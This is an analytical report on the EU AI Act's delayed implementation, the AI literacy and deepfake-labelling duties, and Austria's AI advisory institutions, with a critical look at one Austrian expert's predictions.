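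On 6 June, Poland, then chair of the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to postpone parts of the Act. The responsible commissioner's response is in the title of Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, asked for a pause later that month, as InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* reported. Guidance for general-purpose models was due on 2 May but had still not appeared, and the duties for those models were to begin on 2 August.

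The chief executives of 44 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and Mistral, followed on 3 July with a request for a two-year delay, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). Silicon Canals, which counted more than 45 signatories, reported that they wanted the delay to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

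The European Commission refused to delay the Act. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock," and also ruled out a grace period, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

In September, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a narrower pause, covering only the high-risk stage, until the EU better understood its drawbacks. Euronews (2025) quoted him as saying that the first rules had "landed without major complications". A week later, a Commission official still ruled out an overall moratorium, Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland, kept pressing for a pause. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency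 of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

Opponents of delay included civil society organisations and the testing and certification industry, which expected work from the Act. In a letter published by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, civil society organisations urged governments to pass the necessary national laws and give their regulators enough resources. The letter cited "Let the Clock Run", a statement by the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. IAPP's opinion piece *Don't abandon our values* argued that a long delay would suggest the EU had lost confidence in its own law.

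France Digitale, a lobby group for French start-ups and investors, also objected. It said that companies had spent more than a year adapting to the rules and that reopening them would create "total uncertainty", according to a May 2025 article on BeBeez. The civil society groups that Hacker and colleagues interviewed suggested a temporary moratorium for small and medium-sized companies only, as a compromise.

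There is no known 2025 statement by Gorzala for or against a delay. FFG's agenda *Wettbewerbsvorteil Regulierung* (2025) lists her as the opening speaker at a workshop in Vienna on 21 October, with a talk on what the Act means for applied research. The organisers asked in the workshop's title whether the Act could drive innovation, but the agenda gives only the subject of her talk. In 2024 she told the Austrian forum that speed would be decisive and that authorities had to provide clarity and guidance quickly. Someone with that view could oppose a delay because it prolongs uncertainty, or accept one because the guidance had not arrived.

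The EAIF, whose leadership she had left by then, did support a delay. Its October *Statement on the EU Commission's Apply AI Strategy* (2025) still resembled her 2024 argument that regulation alone would not build a European AI industry and that Europe needed its own models and computing capacity. But in November, its *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) welcomed the proposed delay for high-risk systems as meeting a "long-standing demand" of European start-ups.

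That second statement closely follows KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025), a German press release from the day before. The English version attributes some of the demands to the "AI Federal Association", a literal translation of the German group's name. The statement is good evidence of what the German member wanted, but weaker evidence that associations in all thirteen countries had asked for the same thing.

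### The new dates

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after its spokesman had ruled out a pause. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives the slow work on standards as the main reason for the delay. The amendment also postponed the deadline for the sandboxes, according to legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

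| What is to begin | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in already regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in every member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |

The companies behind the July letter got less than they had asked for. The rules for high-risk systems were delayed by twelve or sixteen months instead of twenty-four, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Mistral, which had wanted to postpone those duties, signed the Code of Practice.

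Supporters of a pause were right that the standards would not be ready. Raposo wrote on 1 September 2026 that the European standards bodies were still working on them. She doubted that the extra time would help, since a company that lacked a standard in 2026 might still lack one in December 2027. The amendment addresses the overlap between laws by allowing one inspection body to assess a product under both the Act and the product rules. But she noted that few bodies are qualified to do both, and that a shortage of qualified bodies had also slowed the medical device rules.

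France Digitale's warning about uncertainty also came true. The amendment took effect six days before the old deadline, so careful companies had to prepare for August 2026 without knowing whether they would need to. The delay reopened the rest of the Act, as the civil society groups had feared, although one result was a new ban on "nudification" apps, which extends protection. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, predicts that the amendment may hurt European companies and the EU's competitiveness, but it is too early to test that.

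The delay also postpones any test of Gorzala's predictions. The deadline for setting up the sandboxes, which she counted among the Act's benefits, has moved back a year. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare their full cost with the relief she expected from common rules, or see whether companies withdraw products as Post feared.

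## AI literacy, labelling and Austria's AI institutions

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers every provider and deployer, whatever the risk level of the system, so even a dental practice that drafts letters with a chatbot falls under it.

### Article 4 and its softer version

Article 4 originally required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI for them (Springlex, *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024). That can include contractors, according to Burges Salmon's *AI literacy*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance. Companies had to consider what all these people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect.

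If a supermarket chain buys a Viennese start-up's tool for ranking job applications, its recruiters would need to know that the tool can rank good candidates too low, and when to overrule it. A cashier who never uses the tool would need no training for it. The start-up's engineers already understand the model, but they may know little about discrimination in hiring.

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reported that national market surveillance authorities would start supervising compliance with Article 4 only on 3 August 2026. Private enforcement was possible earlier, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*. Companies didn't have to test their employees' knowledge. Article 4 itself sets no penalties, as CMS's *Compulsory or optional?* points out. Member states decide on penalties and may choose warnings instead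 of fines.

The Digital Omnibus replaced the text on 27 July 2026, a week before that supervision was due to begin. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The Commission and the member states must help companies, especially smaller ones, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

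Lawmakers justified the change by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and added to the burden on smaller ones. They referred to data on this burden but gave no figures. Companies had also complained that the duty was vague. *Why AI literacy matters now*, an article by the certification company DNV, lists the unclear meaning of "sufficient" among the practical hurdles.

The new wording solves only part of this problem. A small firm no longer has to worry about being in breach because one employee learned nothing, but it still can't tell whether an hour's webinar is enough. Much depends on the Commission's examples. The change matters less for the supermarket chain, because the rules for high-risk systems will require competent, trained people to oversee the tool anyway.

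KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the fact that the duty had survived at all. KI-Campus is a German platform for AI courses, so, like Gorzala, it has an interest in the matter.

### What Gorzala advised

Gorzala promoted AI literacy before the law required it. In her keynote at the Austrian Parliament on 16 April 2024, nearly ten months before Article 4 took effect, she urged people to learn how to use AI and handle its output. She wanted this knowledge both in companies and across the whole population ("in der Breite der Bevölkerung").

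One of Gorzala's examples was an experiment in which the newspaper *Der Standard* asked an image generator for Māori warriors. The picture was impressive but got the context wrong, and she joked that it could have shown the Zillertal, a valley in Tyrol. Users need to know something about the subject to notice such a mistake, so a course on writing good prompts would not be enough.

She also cited RTR's regular report on media literacy. She said Austrians did fairly well on some points, but that the survey did not yet cover AI.

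Gorzala spoke about the media that morning and did not give companies a step-by-step training plan. She sells such help through ACT.AI.NOW, and she could lose some business because of the softer version of Article 4 and the free material that the Commission has to publish.

Her call to educate the whole population is harder to explain by self-interest. Article 4 covers only people who work with AI for a provider or deployer. It does not help a voter who receives a fake recording on the phone, a danger she spent much of her speech on.

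### The fake recording in Slovakia

Gorzala began by describing what generative AI can do for the creative industry. She said a press release or campaign report that once took hours or days now takes minutes, and that film studios can make an actor look younger or speak Chinese. She mentioned the Paris music research institute IRCAM, which recreates the voices of singers such as Édith Piaf and Falco.

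The same techniques can produce deepfakes. She thought the image of the pope in a white down jacket was fairly harmless, but 2024 was a year of many elections. In Argentina, she said, both sides had already used generative AI to discredit each other. Her slides included figures on the growth of deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud. There is no source for them in the transcript, but her argument doesn't depend on them.

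Her main example was Slovakia's election in September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake audio recording about a candidate appeared online and, by her account, spread hundreds of thousands of times. Parties could not issue press statements during the last 48 hours, so it was hard to correct the record. She concluded that the recording had "a massive impact" on the election.

That conclusion goes too far. In the best-known fake recording, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Gorzala linked the message to the war in Ukraine. Šimečka's party finished about five percentage points behind the winner, but the result alone can't show how many people changed their vote because of the recording. Her point about timing still holds, because a fake that appears just before a period of silence gives its victim almost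 no chance to answer.

### A rule with an exception everywhere

The Act addresses deepfakes in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the following duties under the article, each of which also has an exception for law enforcement.

| What the Act requires | Who must do it | Other exceptions |
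|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images, audio, video and text | Provider | The tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't change the content substantially |
| Tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is in use | Deployer | None |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | Lighter rules for art, satire and fiction |
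| Disclose that AI wrote or altered a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | A human has reviewed the text or an editor controls it, and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Gorzala covered most of these duties in her speech. She illustrated the exception for art with the Minions, the cartoon characters, saying it would be a great nuisance to write "artificially generated" beside each one. But the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, things or events and could pass for genuine. Minions would not pass for genuine, so they would need no visible label even without the exception.

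Her example of an actor who suddenly speaks Chinese fits better, because viewers might believe he really said the words. The film-maker has to disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film. A note in the credits might be enough.

She also described the duty to label AI-generated text too broadly, as applying whenever there is no editorial control. A shop would not normally have to label product descriptions written by AI, because they don't inform the public about a matter of public interest.

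She ended this part of the speech by complaining that there was "a rule with an exception" everywhere, which caused great confusion among consumers and in the media industry. She said clarity was urgently needed.

Most of the exceptions have good reasons behind them. If every text that had passed through a grammar checker carried a warning, readers would soon ignore the warnings. But the law also exempts text that a language model wrote and an editor approved, because someone answers for the content. Readers therefore can't tell from a missing label whether a journalist or a language model wrote an article.

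### Can someone remove the mark?

Gorzala also asked whether people could use the same technology to remove the machine-readable marks, and they often can. One common kind of mark is information attached to the file, which a screenshot doesn't copy. A watermark in the pixels or sound is harder to remove, but heavy compression or another AI tool can damage it.

The European Commission announced a voluntary code in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code generally requires providers that sign it to use "multilayered" marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Combining several marks makes removal more difficult, because one may survive if another fails, but it can't help when somebody runs an openly available model on a private computer and switches the marking off.

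Tristan Post, the AI lecturer from Munich, made a more basic objection on the panel. He said he could clone a child's voice and ring the parents to ask for money, and he questioned whether an AI Act would stop people willing to do that. He compared them to drivers who ignore a speed limit, but the comparison also weakens his objection, because speed limits still slow down most drivers. Post thought that people also had to understand the dangers of the technology, which is similar to Gorzala's argument for media literacy.

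### What the 2026 guidance settled

The clarity Gorzala had asked for in April 2024 came more than two years later. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026 and its guidelines on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

The European Commission explains who counts as a deployer or provider in the media. A news outlet whose editors use AI for articles on current events is a deployer, but the individual journalists are not. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity is also a deployer. Its client is not, as long as the client only orders the advertisement and doesn't decide whether or how the agency uses AI. A company that retrains someone else's image generator and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider and is responsible for marking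 the generated images.

Routine spelling and grammar corrections fall under the exceptions, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. A label is probably required even when nobody meant to deceive. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* read the May draft of the guidelines this way, and the Act's definition of a deepfake doesn't mention intent.

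The guidelines have settled much of the confusion for newsrooms with a legal department, but they take about fifty pages to explain a single article of the Act, which lends some support to Gorzala's complaint. They are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

Under the new rules, a political party that made a fake like the Slovak recording would be a deployer and would have to label it, but a private person acting for purely personal reasons would not. An anonymous forger would leave the label off, and an authority would have two days before the election to identify the forger.

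The social network that spread the recording would not be a deployer either, because it had no say in how the forger used the AI system. The provider of the voice-cloning tool would have to mark the audio. This could help most, because a journalist could check the file and report the same day that it was artificial. But a missing mark would not prove the recording genuine. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks, although the largest ones have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

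### Austria's Service Desk and the enforcement authorities

National authorities supervise most of the companies that have to follow Articles 4 and 50, so supervision depends largely on what each country has set up. Austria moved early to offer advice. Its National Council approved the AI Service Desk at RTR on 31 January 2024, according to Digital Austria. RTR's media division answers questions from media companies, and its telecommunications and postal division answers everyone else's.

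At the forum in April, an audience member asked how other countries helped small firms that had no in-house lawyers and also faced questions about data protection, copyright and workers' rights. Gorzala compared Spain, which was building a new AI authority, with the Netherlands, which was adding AI to the work of its existing authorities. She didn't say which approach she preferred. A new authority can bring scarce experts together but takes time to build. Existing authorities know their industries and can start sooner, but each needs its own staff who understand AI.

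She praised the Service Desk as a good and unusual solution for the period before an AI authority existed. She also pointed out that many countries were setting up advisory boards like Austria's, on which she sat. She said that speed would now matter most.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities, but governments across the EU were slow. The EU gives the late establishment of these authorities, along with the late standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Gorzala had foreseen the governments' delay, which companies could do nothing about.

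It is unclear whether Austria met the deadline. An undated Digital Austria page describes the authorities' work as still to come and names no market surveillance authority. It describes the Service Desk both as the national body that coordinates and monitors the rules and as a source of expertise for the authorities that will enforce them. But the page probably dates from 2024, since it promises a revised AI strategy for that year. It therefore can't show whether Austria named its authorities on time.

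A start-up with doubts about its product will speak more openly to an adviser than to an office that might later fine it. If Austria gives RTR the jobs of both advising and enforcing, it will therefore need to keep the two roles separate.

### The Advisory Board's requests to the next government

Eight days after Austria's parliamentary election of September 2024, the AI Advisory Board (Beirat für Künstliche Intelligenz) and the research council FORWIT published seven requests to the next government. The two-page *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024) sets out the requests and carries the signatures of the two chairs. As deputy chair, Gorzala presumably knew the text, but it doesn't show which parts came from her.

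Three of the requests concerned institutions:

- **A new AI strategy.** The existing one dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the board wanted it completely rewritten to cover large language models. All ministries would then agree on a plan for carrying it out.
- **A state secretariat for digitalisation.** It would coordinate AI policy within the government and have enough staff to do so.
- **An independent national competence centre for AI.** It would teach the public AI literacy, help companies and public bodies train their staff, including teachers, and give its partners access to powerful computers.

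The competence centre comes closest to what Gorzala had called for in parliament, where she wanted AI literacy for the whole population and complained that Europe's computing power was too scattered. The board suggested starting with MUSICA, a supercomputer due by summer 2025, and letting schools, universities, companies and public offices experiment on it. A public centre would make it cheaper for small companies to comply with Article 4. It would also compete with private trainers, including ACT.AI.NOW, so the board's request ran against the business interest of its deputy chair.

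The board also wanted Austria to join every European AI initiative and to attract the research centres of global AI companies, as Zurich and Munich had done. It recommended using differential privacy to open up data for training AI. This method adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's data. Finally, the board asked for measures to protect media diversity and public trust.

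Austria has acted on some of this. The government that took office in March 2025 has a state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, although he is also responsible for other matters such as the civil service. In the same month, the EU's supercomputing partnership chose Austria as a site for an "AI Factory", a centre that gives companies and researchers computing power and advice. The board had named such a factory as one possible way to build its competence centre.
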